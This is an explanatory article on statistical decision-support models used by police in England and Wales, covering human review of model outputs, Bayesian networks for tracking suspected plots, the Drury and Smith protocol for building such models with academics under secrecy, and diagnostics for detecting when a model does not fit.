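# When police should disregard a decision-support model and go back to its developers

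## What are police decision-support models, and what does a human in the loop do?

A police decision-support model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output informs a person's decision. The output is usually a number, such as the chance that someone on probation will offend again, or a ranked list, such as a town's streets in order of burglary risk. An officer or analyst considers it alongside what else the police know, and someone then decides whether to send a patrol, open an investigation, offer protection or do nothing.

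Automated decision-making has no human in the loop. For example, a model might estimate how likely an investigation is to succeed. If a sergeant reads the estimate and then decides whether to keep the case open, the model supports the decision. If software closes every case that scores below 10%, the decision is automated, even though the model and its scores are the same. If a sergeant closes every case below 10% without opening the file, the process falls somewhere between decision support and automation.

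Police decision-support models can score people, cases or places. West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case to score each individual's likelihood of reoffending, according to *England and Wales*, an August 2026 article by the civil-liberties group Statewatch. The article also lists a tool that scores cases by estimating the chance of "investigative success" in minor assaults and public order offences. Hot-spot models score places. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that takes a weather forecast, a time and a place, and outputs a yes or a no.

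A rarer type of model follows a single suspected plot as it develops. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (Drury and Smith, 2024) uses the example of a lone attacker planning to drive a vehicle into a crowd. The model estimates which phase the suspect has reached, from recruitment and training, through choosing a target and getting equipment, to travelling to the target. The paper also includes a protocol for when police should drop a model and go back to its academic designers.

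These outputs protect nobody unless a force has staff to act on them. Spence, Polajnar and Sayer (2024), who spent a year on predictive modelling for police, point out in *Can police ethically implement complex algorithms?* that such models can only show whom or where to target.

### The people around the model

The operator is the officer or analyst who reads the output and acts on it or passes it on. An in-house team of police staff runs, adjusts and maintains the model. The external developers, who may be academics or a company, designed it. A senior officer is responsible for the decision. In a small force, one analyst may well be both the operator and the entire in-house team.

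The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) makes chief officers responsible for when and how their forces use AI, and for operational decisions based on its output. Because no chief constable can read every score, the College of Policing (2025), the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells project leads to record the names of the people who authorise a tool's use and, where appropriate, the roles that act on its output. This guidance covers only overt use, which probably excludes a model that secretly tracks a terrorist suspect.

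These people know different things about the same model. In late 2016, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who built, managed or bought machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries (*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, 2018). One was a contractor who had built a knife-crime risk score for gang members for a big city's police. The contractor agreed a target accuracy of around 75% with the department and cut the number of variables from 18,000 to eight. An officer reading that score sees none of the 17,992 discarded variables and cannot tell whether one of them matters in a particular case. Developers, in turn, may not know what police need. Spence and colleagues found that police often lack machine-learning expertise, while data scientists working apart from them can spend their time on projects with no operational use.

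"Human in the loop" is the usual name for having a person review a model's output before anyone acts on it. The College of Policing defines it as "combining machine and human intelligence to inform decision making". This definition is loose enough to cover an officer who investigates every doubtful score and, almost as well, one who glances at the screen and clicks "accept".

For *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues (2026) interviewed police, prosecutors, barristers, officials, overseers and technology companies. According to Northumbria University, which published the work, they found that the human in the loop often exists in name only and gives a false sense of assurance. They also warn that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right, and so miss its rare errors. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output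 without enough checking automation bias. Selective adherence is a different failing, in which people follow the advice mainly when it matches their own view.

A human in the loop who does the job properly judges both whether the output is right about the case at hand and whether the model should be scoring such a case at all. Official descriptions of the role focus on the output and give much less detail about the model. A numerical example shows why the two judgements can differ.

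### Probabilities in an invented example

Suppose a police force receives 1,000 reports of domestic abuse between partners in a year, and serious violence follows 50 of them within twelve months. Before anyone knows any details of a new report, the chance that serious violence will follow it is 5%. Statisticians call this the prior probability.

Now an officer records that the partner has made threats to kill. In the force's past cases, such threats appeared in 30 of the 50 reports that were followed by serious violence (60%) and in 95 of the 950 that were not (10%).

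| | Serious violence followed | No serious violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to kill recorded | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No threats recorded | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

So 125 reports include threats, and 30 of those ended in serious violence. That is 24%, the posterior probability, meaning the probability after the evidence. Bayes' rule is the general recipe for getting from one to the other. Multiply the prior by how common the evidence is among the cases that end badly, then divide by how common the evidence is overall:

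(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.24

If the officer records no threats, the same calculation gives 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%, so the risk is lower but not zero.

A Bayesian network does this for many uncertain quantities at once. It is a graph with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it directly influences. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the quantities that point to it. In this example, an arrow would run from "the partner is dangerous" to "threats to kill", and the table for threats would contain the 60% and the 10%. A modeller could add "the couple has recently separated", with an arrow to "the partner is dangerous". The 5% prior would then become two numbers, one for recently separated couples and one for the rest. When someone enters a new fact, software updates the probabilities of everything else in the graph.

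The numbers in the tables can come from expert judgement as well as from counts. Drury and Smith rely on the judgement of police and criminologists for many of theirs, because data on serious plots are so sparse. The arrows are assumptions too, and so are the missing arrows, since leaving one out means assuming that one thing has no direct influence on another.

If the force treats every report with threats as high risk, it will make two kinds of mistake. The 95 flagged reports that are not followed by violence are false positives. Each one takes officers' time and may bring police into a family's life for no good reason. The 20 unflagged reports that end in serious violence are false negatives. Flagging more cases usually means fewer false negatives and more false positives, and statistics cannot determine how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative.

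Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The flag is correct for 885 of the 1,000 reports, or 88.5%, but a model that flagged nobody would be correct for 950. A modeller in a regional police department described the same problem to Veale and colleagues with a model that predicted where cars would crash. Hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash, so its accuracy looked like 100%, which delighted senior managers. But its precision, the share of predicted crashes that really happened, was only 20%.

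Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. Serious violence should follow about 24% of the reports that score 24%, and about 2.3% of those that score 2.3%. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that scored all 1,000 reports at 5% would be perfectly calibrated if serious violence followed 5% of them, but it wouldn't help police choose whom to protect.

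### Override and disregard

Imagine that a woman reports her partner to this force. Nobody has recorded threats to kill, so the model's output is 2.3%. The officer who visits her learns that the man has just quit his job, emptied their bank account and started asking her sister where she sleeps. The model has no input for any of this, and the officer treats the case as high risk despite the model's output.

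That is an override, meaning that the officer departs from the output in one case while still treating the model as sound. The model may well be sound, because its own figures imply that about 20 of every 875 low-scoring reports will end in serious violence, and the officer has good reason to think this is one of them. The next report can go through the model as usual.

Suppose the force starts using the same model to score reports of adult children abusing their elderly parents, although the developers built it entirely from reports about couples. A year later, the in-house team looks at 200 of the new reports that scored 2.3%. If the scores were accurate, serious violence would have followed about five of them, but it followed 24.

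Overrides can't fix this, because nobody knows which of the 200 low scores to doubt, and the officers who relied on them may have had no special facts to go on. The problem is model misfit, a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the situation police are applying it to. The right response is to disregard the model, meaning to stop relying on its outputs because the model itself is in doubt. The force can still use it for couples while officers assess reports about elderly parents by another method, the fallback.

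It should also call the developers. The 60% and the 10% may be wrong for this group, in which case the in-house team could re-estimate them. But the danger to an elderly parent may depend on things missing from the graph, such as who controls the pension or who provides the care. Then new estimates won't be enough, and someone who understands why the graph is structured as it is will have to redraw it.

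Police can mistake one situation for the other. An officer who overrides the model thirty times in a month, and records each occasion as a one-off, may be unintentionally hiding that the model doesn't fit those cases. A force that scraps its model because a woman with a low score was killed may be making the opposite mistake, since a score of 2.3% never meant that she was safe. Police can't tell the two situations apart from a single bad outcome, but they can from a pattern across many cases, and sometimes sooner from what they know about the case. An officer who knew that the model was built on data about couples could have raised the alarm at the first report about an elderly parent, a year before the figures came in.

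Having 200 reports also makes the example easier than real life. Police tracking a suspected attack are dealing with one plot, and as Drury and Smith point out, most of the relevant data comes to light only after the attack or after police have stepped in.

### How many tools there are, and who built them

Whether a force can go back to a model's developers depends partly on who they are. In December 2025, Taka and colleagues published an interim map of 58 AI tools in criminal justice, the best count for England and Wales. They searched the websites of police bodies, forces, companies and universities, then held 16 interviews and three follow-ups to check their findings and identify tools they had missed. Nine of the interviewees were police officers, from seven forces. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces.

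Companies developed 57% of the tools, police built 22% in-house, and police and academics developed 9% together. The paper doesn't explain the remaining 12%. A third of the tools were in regular use, and 38% had reached a trial. Most were for the early work of community policing, intelligence and investigation. Two had a role in charging decisions, and none had a role in sentencing.

Taka and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their map. Some people ignored or refused their invitations, a couple withdrew, and many forces had no representative. Two other limits matter particularly for decision-support models. The map includes only tools that learn from data, so it might exclude a Bayesian network that experts had filled in by hand. It also relies on public sources and willing interviewees, so it will tend to miss whatever police keep secret. There could be quite a few more plot models than the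 map shows.

The map also covers much besides decision support, including transcription, translation and redaction. The closest match to decision support is the "synthesis" category, for tools that combine data to predict or profile. This category contains 33% of the 58 tools, or about 19.

The later version, which Lawal and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 70 tools. Northumbria University counts 27 of them as live and about 34 as at trial or pilot stage. Statewatch also counts 27 in use, but only 27 in trials and the rest as experimental or unknown, so the two probably define "trial" differently. The commercial share was 52%, slightly lower than before.

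Statewatch still counted 19 tools in the synthesis group. Tools that generate text or other content rose from about 15 to 28. Some of that rise may reflect better searching by the researchers, but on these figures nearly all the growth is in drafting and summarising, and hardly any is in prediction.

About five of the 58 tools (9%) came from academic collaborations. A force that wants to consult its model's developers will far more often contact a company or its own staff than a university.

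## How can academics build a model whose police data they may not see?

Drury and Smith, statisticians at the University of Warwick, designed their protocol for police forces that want academics to build a model of serious crime but must keep some information from them. Police need outside help because they usually have few modelling specialists of their own. But a suspect who learned what data police can collect, or how they interpret it, could hide signs of their activity or plant false ones. The police therefore keep their data, their methods and the working version of the model behind a firewall, a security boundary that the external developers cannot cross.

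Police have often guessed which harmless problem resembled the secret one, copied the method that worked on it, and built their own model in-house. Drury and Smith call this perilous for anyone who only partly understands the field they are borrowing from. There may be no harmless problem that is similar enough, and the copied model gets little quality control.

Academics can build the model from sources that don't reveal what police know about a live suspect. Criminologists publish accounts of how certain crimes develop, and journalists and scholars describe past cases. A contact inside the force can pass on the less sensitive facts. Police can also generate artificial data with their own software, calibrate it with secret information and give the academics the result.

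### Three layers

Drury and Smith use a "plot model", a three-layer Bayesian network that follows one suspect over time. The deepest layer is the phase the suspect has reached. One phase, "inactive", means the suspect has given up, and it is permanent in the model. The middle layer contains the tasks the suspect has to carry out before moving to another phase. Police can rarely observe the phase or the tasks directly, but they do observe the signals in the surface layer, each of which is evidence about one task.

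The arrows run from phase to task and from task to signal. No arrow runs straight from phase to signal, so a signal can change the estimated phase only by changing the estimate of what the suspect is doing. With one phase, one task and one signal, the whole model is a product of three tables, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(phase, task, signal) = P(phase) × P(task | phase) × P(signal | task)

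This lets the two teams divide the work. The academics can fill in the first two tables from published sources, put a guess in the third, and write software that runs with any numbers. Police can then replace the third table without changing the rest or telling anyone what they put in it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a person in a certain phase has an 80% chance of being engaged in a certain task, and an inactive person has a 10% chance. The academics guess that police will see the signal in 60% of weeks when the task is under way and in 20% of weeks when it isn't. The chance of seeing the signal is then:

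- for someone in the phase, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
- for someone inactive, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

The signal is about 2.2 times as likely if the suspect is in this phase as if the suspect is inactive. If police had thought there was a 5% chance that the suspect was in this phase and a 95% chance that the suspect was inactive, seeing the signal would raise the 5% to about 10%.

But suppose police know that the signal is much noisier than the academics guessed, and appears in 50% of weeks when nobody is doing the task. Once they change that one number, the same sighting raises the probability from 5% to only 5.6%. If a reliable informant tells them that the task is under way, the signal no longer matters and the probability rises to about 30%.

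A missing piece of the graph is harder to deal with. A suspect might find a way to go ahead without doing this task. Police would then see no signal that week, and with the academics' original numbers the model would lower the probability from 5% to about 3%, although the suspect is as dangerous as before. Correcting the signal's reliability wouldn't help, because the graph doesn't include the other route.

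### What the tests covered

Smith had published an earlier version of the model with a colleague at the Alan Turing Institute. Bunnin and Smith (2019), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Criminal Investigations*, set out the updating rule. For each active phase, the model compares how likely the evidence is in that phase with how likely it is for someone inactive. On a logarithmic scale the update is just addition:

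new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood of the evidence in this phase / likelihood if inactive)

Between observations, the model also shifts some probability from each phase to the phases that can follow it, because the suspect may have moved on.

Bunnin and Smith tested their model on imaginary people, because they considered it clearly unethical to use data about known suspects. They wrote 24 weeks of observations by hand for two scenarios. The estimated threat rose in the scenario where the suspect's behaviour looked more and more like preparation for an attack, and fell in the one where the suspicious activity faded away. So the arithmetic works as they intended, but made-up data can't show whether real plotters behave like the model.

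Their sensitivity checks are more informative. They invented another suspect, for whom evidence of an attack mounted over about 26 weeks, and changed the starting probabilities while keeping the observations the same. Raising the initial probability that the suspect was harmless from 5% to 27% made almost no difference by the end, when the probability of the most advanced phase was 43% either way. Even with an initial probability of 96% that the suspect was harmless, the model ended with 5% for harmless and 62% for the most advanced phase.

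The model did much worse when its starting probability that the suspect was in the training phase was 96%. After the same 26 weeks of evidence, it still gave a 73% probability to training and only 12% to the most advanced phase. Half a year of contrary evidence is apparently not always enough to correct a confident mistake about how far a plot has got.

Drury and Smith write that errors in how fast suspects move between phases are not too critical if the values are roughly right. The earlier figures from Bunnin and Smith support this up to a point. With the weekly chance of leaving a phase set at 0.1%, their model gave the most advanced phase a probability of 15% in week 15. At 1% the probability was 16%, but at 10% it was 41%. An officer deciding that week whether to step in might well act differently at 41% than at 16%.

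They also tested whether the choice of phases mattered by merging two phases into one and, separately, splitting one phase in two. The probabilities added up roughly as they should. This is reassuring about small differences in how a modeller divides up a plot, but less so about a plot that doesn't go through anything like those phases.

*A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups* (Shenvi, Bunnin and Smith, 2023) extended the approach to groups. The system runs one model for each suspect, adds a network showing how much each pair communicates, and combines the results into warning scores. Analysts can replace values inside the model when they have better information from elsewhere. The test case was again hypothetical, with four people and ten weeks of synthetic data, but the types of data resembled those that security analysts use.

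The scores drew on four measures, each between 0 and 1: the group's overall progress, the threat from its individual members, how much its pairs communicated, and how many of the possible ties between members existed. With the same evidence, the score reached the 0.2 threshold by week 3 when Shenvi and colleagues multiplied only the two highest measures, but not until week 7 when they multiplied all four. They left the choice of measures and threshold to the authorities, who would have to calibrate both from experience. In an earlier version of the paper, Shenvi and colleagues also warned that such indicators can't guarantee that an attack is imminent and are meant to flag people for closer scrutiny.

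### Predicting what happens if police step in

Police want to know what a suspect will do if they leave the plot alone, and also what will happen if they make an arrest or protect a target. Drury and Smith frame this as a choice between actions, one of which is doing nothing. Police give every outcome a value, or utility, that reflects harm to the public and the police resources used. The score of an action is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

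score of action d = sum over outcomes a of [utility of a × probability of a if police choose d]

The model recommends the action with the highest score. Its probabilities have to be right for every action, including those police have never tried in such a case. This requires a causal model, one whose arrows between variables still hold after someone intervenes.

In the simplest kind of causal network, if police force a quantity to take a certain value, the modeller changes only that quantity's probability table, giving the value a probability of one. This doesn't usually work with criminals, because they may notice the intervention and change their plans.

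Drury and Smith summarise the answer that Ramiah, Smith and colleagues reached. The modeller can keep the same graph and swap a few tables, as long as the graph is rich enough to represent the suspect's intent, capability and chances of finding out about the intervention. For interventions that the suspect can discover, police also have to assume that the suspect is intelligent and understands the plot much as they do. They can then work out how such a person would react. Drury and Smith want the plausibility of this assumption tested case by case, which seems wise, since a confused or badly informed suspect could easily violate it. Outsiders couldn't check all of the reasoning in 2024 because one of the two papers behind it was still restricted, awaiting permission for release.

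### A library of plots

Designing a new network for every suspect would be impractical, so the two teams build a library. Each entry is a graph with its probability tables and represents one category of crime. Drury and Smith's example library would cover five kinds of attack by a lone terrorist, each with a different weapon.

The five entries have largely the same phases, but many of their tasks differ. The academics can reuse tables from older entries in a new one, but only if a quantity with the same name means the same thing in both. They therefore spend some effort on names, and sometimes have to rename parts of older entries when they add a new one.

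An entry also has to work as a template for many incidents of its kind. If a category is too broad, it will include plots that unfold too differently for a single graph to suit them all. Narrower categories fit better but mean more entries to build and maintain.

Even one entry may need several sets of tables, both because suspects with different backgrounds and surroundings progress at different speeds and because each possible intervention changes some of the numbers. Most tables stay the same across versions, which keeps the job manageable. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025), which cites the protocol, is about the general problem of filling in a network's tables efficiently.

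### Building an entry

Before the work starts, the academics arrange for at least one member of the police team to learn elicitation, a structured way of questioning experts to turn their judgement into probabilities. Some established methods ask experts for separate estimates and combine them mathematically. Drury and Smith lean towards the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator leads a group discussion towards a consensus, because police colleagues are used to working together and are more likely to agree. However, close colleagues may also overlook the same things.

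The academics then build a prototype entirely from open sources. They choose the graph, with police advising on whatever they can share, and ask the police which of three classes each probability table belongs to.

| Class of table | What the academics know | What goes into the prototype | What police do behind the firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareable | The expert judgement and the data | Expert estimates, updated with the data | Use it, and refresh it when needed |
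| Partly shareable | Some of the evidence, but less than police | The best estimate from open sources | Refine it with secret evidence |
| Secret | Very little | A dummy entry, labelled as one | Overwrite it |

A dummy entry is a stand-in number, like the guessed 60% and 20% in the example above. Drury and Smith recommend making the dummies look as plausible as possible to police and checking them against published cases where there are any. The labels are important because a plausible dummy doesn't look odd, and an in-house team that forgot to replace one would be basing decisions about a real suspect on an academic's guess.

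Next the academics write the software and run it on simulated plots and on what they can reconstruct of real past ones. They include diagnostics that police can repeat later, which are statistical checks comparing the model's predictions with what was observed. They also record why they chose the graph, where the numbers came from and how they used the data. Because nothing in the prototype is secret, they can send it for peer review. Finally, police receive a simplified version of the code and a handbook with worked examples that include the diagnostics.

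The in-house team first checks that it can reproduce the handbook's results. Both teams then try the prototype on artificial data from police. If the artificial data are sound but the outputs still look implausible, Drury and Smith see two likely causes. The graph may be wrong, in which case the academics must question the experts again. Or the academics may have guessed badly about the secret tables. In that case, police can hint at better numbers or, if a hint would reveal too much, leave the academics' version as it is and accept the mismatch.

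That last option makes sense for security, but it can make later problems harder to diagnose. The academics may end up with a copy that police know to be wrong in places. If police come back a year later with a problem, the academics will be examining a different model from the one that went wrong, and they won't know exactly how the two differ.

Police now make their own version behind the firewall. They adjust the graph, mostly around the signals, where the academics' guesses tend to be worst. The trained facilitator elicits the secret probabilities from colleagues, and the team adds its own data the way the academics demonstrated. The team then runs the diagnostics on everything available and, if the results are good enough, writes an in-house handbook.

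### Reporting faults without revealing secrets

The first in-house version is unlikely to be good enough. In Drury and Smith's experience, the code may be extremely slow or not run at all, and the outputs may be absurd or too uncertain to help anyone decide.

Police report such faults in general terms that leave out anything confidential. They might say that the model keeps underestimating the threat from a certain type of person, or that it learns too slowly from new evidence to be useful in an operation. The academics reply in equally general terms, perhaps suggesting that the graph omits one of the ways in which the threat can arise, or that police have set the reliability of some signals too high. The academics then change their own version of the model, and police copy the change into theirs.

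The exchange continues until the model is "requisite", a term from decision analysis that here means the in-house team can find no shortcoming that makes the outputs inadequate. The team then tests the model on confidential records of past criminals or current suspects, which may start another round.

This stopping rule depends heavily on the skill of the people looking for faults. An in-house team that can't recognise its model's faults will stop while they remain. Some faults are very hard to recognise. Drury and Smith explain that when the quantities in the middle of a network are systematically missing from the data, completely different accounts of what is going on can fit the evidence equally well, however many cases police collect. Only strong outside knowledge can distinguish between these accounts. Drury and Smith add that this takes a well-equipped statistician, who will usually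 be on the academic team.

Some wrong assumptions do little harm. In their first vehicle-attack model, the Warwick team assumed that a suspect's tasks developed independently of one another. Drury and Smith call this assumption "heroic" and "extremely dubious", but say the model still predicted the phases of an attack very well, though they give no figures. If they are right, one false assumption isn't enough reason for police to drop a model. It matters more whether the assumption makes the predictions police rely on unreliable.

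Once the entry works, someone has to maintain it. The phases of a plot and how fast people move through them usually change slowly, and the tasks change somewhat faster. The signals can change quickly, as technology develops and criminals adapt. In-house specialists do most of the maintenance by refreshing the tables regularly and occasionally making small changes to the graph. The academics help with the open-source parts and advise on methods. Drury and Smith don't say how big a change to the graph has to be before police should ask the academics to make it.

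### A live incident, and the rule

When police have a suspect, they look for the library entry that best matches the suspect's likely affiliation, broad intent and type of plot. They load the benchmark probabilities for that category, which are estimated from past incidents and expert knowledge. The in-house team then adjusts these probabilities using what police know about the suspect. As the team enters new observations, the model updates its predictions, including what would probably happen under each intervention police are considering.

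When police can't tell which category the suspect belongs to, they can run several entries side by side, give each a starting probability, and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. This works well if one of the entries is about right. If none is, the probabilities will still add up to 100%, and the least bad entry will gain at the expense of the others.

Suppose police start with two entries at 50% each. They then see a pattern of behaviour that should turn up once in 1,000 plots according to the first entry, and once in 10,000 according to the second. The first entry's probability rises to 91%. An operator who saw only that figure might take it as strong support for the first entry, when it might only mean that the second fits the behaviour even worse.

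After the incident, court hearings and reports often reveal what the suspect was doing, and police can use this to improve the tables. If the suspect turns out to be innocent, police can't keep the data tied to that person, but Drury and Smith say police can first use it to improve the probabilities. This would help reduce a bias in the public record, which contains far more about people who carried out attacks than about innocent people who briefly looked suspicious.

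The procedure depends on the library containing an entry with a suitable structure, which Drury and Smith assume in the first step. As an incident unfolds, the in-house team would use standard Bayesian diagnostics to check for signs that the chosen model was inappropriate. If they find any, Drury and Smith write, police must disregard the tool's outputs and go back to the academics.

They say little else about it. They set no threshold for how bad a diagnostic has to look, no time limit for the academics to reply, and no fallback for police to use in the meantime. Police might default to whatever analysts did before, which Shenvi and colleagues describe as a mostly informal process that depends on each analyst's experience.

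"Choice of model" could also refer to two problems. Police may have picked the wrong model when the library has a better one, and a competent in-house team could perhaps make that switch by itself. Or no model in the library may fit, so someone has to build or redraw one. Under the rule, police go to the academics in both cases.

The academics would then have to help without seeing the incident. The protocol lets them do this through sanitised complaints and general replies, but the two teams developed that exchange for building a library, when they could repeat it as often as they needed. With a suspect who may be days from an attack, they might have time for only one round. How much a force could safely reveal about a live case, and whether general advice would be specific enough to act on, would probably vary a lot between incidents.

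Drury and Smith write that co-creation teams have successfully applied their protocols across a wide range of secure uses, but they report no field evaluation. In September 2024, while still filling several libraries with different police teams, they promised to publish findings later. Secrecy is a good reason to leave out case details, but reporting how many times police had disregarded a plot model, and how long the academics took to answer, would probably reveal very little.

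## How can police tell that they are using the wrong model?

Drury and Smith don't say which "standard Bayesian diagnostics" the in-house team should use. Some diagnostics work within a single incident, by comparing each new observation with the probability the model gave it beforehand. Others need outcomes from many cases, so they are better suited to tools that score thousands of reports a year than to plot models.

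### Measuring surprise

When something happens that the model called unlikely, the model gets a penalty. The usual penalty is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

S = −log p(what happened)

An event that had a 50% chance costs 0.69, and one that had a 1% chance costs 4.6. Even a perfect model runs up penalties, because unlikely things sometimes happen, so the total means little by itself. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, compare it with the total that the model's own probabilities imply. Before each observation, they work out the expected penalty E and its variance V by summing over everything that could happen:

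E = −Σ p log p

V = Σ p (log p)² − E²

After a series of observations, the standardised score is:

Z = (total S − total E) / √(total V)

If the model is right and there are enough observations, Z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. A value outside that range is a reason to suspect that the model is wrong.

Suppose a model gives a signal a 20% chance of appearing in any week, and police see it in 6 of the first 10 weeks. The total penalty is 6 × 1.609 + 4 × 0.223 = 10.55. The expected total is 5.00 with a standard deviation of 1.75, so Z is 3.16. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the penalty. The same figures then become −10.55, −5.00 and −3.16, and a bad fit gives a negative Z.)

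Ten weeks is rather few for the normal approximation, which puts the chance of a Z this high below 0.1%. The exact chance of six or more signals is 0.6%. The model still looks doubtful, but an in-house team with so little data should use the exact figure.

Forensic scientists can use the same kind of running score. The 2013 paper *Computational aspects of DNA mixture analysis* applies it to samples containing DNA from several people, with separate plots for the prosecution's and the defence's accounts of who contributed. A large upward jump marks a place where the sample does not fit the account. Because each account has its own plot, the plots can show that both fit badly.

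### The best model in the library can still be wrong

Now suppose that the library has only one other entry, which gives the signal a 10% chance each week. To compare the two, police can divide the probability that one model gave to all the observations by the probability that the other gave. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor:

(0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴) / (0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴) ≈ 40

If police started with a probability of 50% on each entry, the 20% model now has a probability of 40/41, or 97.6%. But its Z is still 3.16. Its probability is high only because the rival model fits the data even worse, with a Z of 5.27.

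Police can expose the problem by adding a deliberately crude alternative model, which *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) calls a "straw model". A straw model is useful even if nobody believes it, as long as it is simple to calculate and likely to do better than the real model when the real model's assumptions fail. In this example, it could treat the signal as a coin toss. Suppose police give it a starting probability of 1% and split the remaining 99% equally between the two library entries.

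| Weekly chance of the signal | Total penalty | Final probability, library only | Final probability with the straw model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.55 | 97.6% | 56% |
| 10% | 14.24 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% (straw model) | 6.93 | not included | 42% |

The straw model's probability rises from 1% to 42%, because it gave the observations about 37 times the probability that the 20% model did. Laskey proved that if the real model is right, the chance that a rival chosen in advance will give the observations at least 37 times the probability that the real model does is at most 1 in 37. The rival has to be chosen in advance because anyone can invent a model afterwards that predicts exactly what happened.

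Other statisticians also separate choosing a model from checking it. *Searching Multiregression Dynamic Models of Resting-State fMRI Networks Using Integer Programming* (2015), which adapts these diagnostics to brain networks that change over time, first finds the best candidate and then checks whether it fits adequately. In *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (2019), Wilkerson and Smith compared three models of family hardship and children's hospital admissions in New Zealand. The best one still overestimated how many families with high social and economic standing had experienced many stressful events. They add that if no candidate is clearly best, the right model may lie outside the set. The 97.6% shows that this can also happen when one candidate is clearly best.

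### Finding the part that doesn't fit

A Bayesian network may have dozens of probability tables, and a bad total score doesn't show which of them is wrong. Cowell, Dawid and Spiegelhalter argue in *Sequential model criticism in probabilistic expert systems* (1993) that developers must keep checking a network's initial graph and probabilities against its predictions, even if the network updates its probabilities as cases come in. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe three monitors for this, all using the logarithmic penalty.

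The global monitor adds up the penalty for all the evidence in every case:

G = −Σ log p(all the evidence in case i, given the earlier cases)

The difference between two models' global monitors is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between the models. A node monitor scores the model's prediction of one quantity in the graph, either before anyone enters the rest of the case (the unconditional version) or afterwards (the conditional version). A parent-child monitor scores one row of one table. For example, it could check how often a certain signal appeared in only the weeks when a certain task was under way.

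Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested the monitors on a network for diagnosing heart and lung disease in newborns, using 168 cases from Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. An expert had estimated that 20% of babies who were short of oxygen at birth would have a particular circulation disorder, but 19 of the 31 such babies (61%) had it. Three of the 21 parent-child monitors showed that a vague starting guess would have predicted better than the expert's figures.

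Many of the node monitors had negative scores, some below −5 when the network used the expert's original numbers. A strongly negative score (Z) means that likely outcomes happened even more often than the model predicted, so its probabilities were too cautious. An operator who looks only for unexpected outcomes would miss this.

Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, give a clearer example of tracing a fault. They fitted a network to the medical records of 392 women. The node monitor for diabetes went outside the usual limits after roughly the 300th woman. They then ran parent-child monitors for each combination of high or low blood glucose and high or low body mass index. The network predicted badly only for women with low glucose and a high body mass index, so a developer would know where to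 start.

Police following a live plot can't do this as easily. A parent-child monitor works only when someone has observed both the quantity and its parents, and in a plot model the parent of each signal is a hidden task. Until an informant or a court case reveals what the suspect was doing, the in-house team can mostly use only node monitors for the signals. These can show that a signal is behaving oddly, but not whether the cause is its table, the task above it or the graph.

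### Evidence that doesn't belong together

Sometimes each observation is ordinary but the combination is strange. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that needs only the probabilities a network already produces:

conf(x, y) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y)]

Pieces of evidence from a coherent case should usually make one another more likely, which gives a negative number. A positive number is a sign of possible conflict.

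Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a suspect visits a possible target this week, a 20% chance that the suspect's phone never leaves home, and a 0.3% chance of both. If police then observe both events, the conflict is log₂(0.3 × 0.2 / 0.003) = log₂ 20, or about 4.3.

The officers may have followed the wrong person, or the suspect may own a second phone that the model leaves out. Jensen and colleagues point out that police can't use the model alone to tell flawed data from a case outside the model, so someone has to investigate.

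In their own test, they found an error in the data. They asked the builder of a large network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disease for a full set of normal findings, which produced a conflict of 23.3. They traced the conflict to one part of the network, where the builder had given a reading of 200 microvolts instead of 540. Correcting that reading lowered the conflict to −1.5.

A positive score can also come from a rare case that the model does cover. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability that the suspect left the phone at home on purpose, and the two observations raise it to 40%. That is a 40-fold increase, and log₂ 40 is 5.3. Since this is greater than the score of 4.3, Jensen and colleagues would say that this hypothesis can explain the conflict away. Police would still want separate evidence for it.

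A conflict score above zero isn't enough to show that a model is wrong. In an example Laskey gives, a correct model produces a positive score 55% of the time. Large scores are stronger evidence. The conflict measure compares the model with a straw model in which all the observations are unrelated, so Laskey's limit applies. If the model is right, the chance of a score of 4.3 or more is at most about 5%, and the chance of a score of 23.3 or more is less than one in 10 million.

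Police can also check whether two sources of evidence agree about something that can't be observed directly, such as whether a task is under way. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) splits the evidence about a chosen part of a graph into two sets and tests whether they agree. If phone records suggest that a task is almost certainly under way and surveillance suggests that it almost certainly isn't, averaging the two would hide the conflict, which is more useful to know about than the average.

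### Comparing real data with simulated data

The logarithmic penalty cannot be used to detect a wrong model if the model gives a signal a 50% chance each week. The penalty is 0.69 whether or not the signal appears, so its variance is zero and Z cannot be calculated, even if the signal appears ten weeks running.

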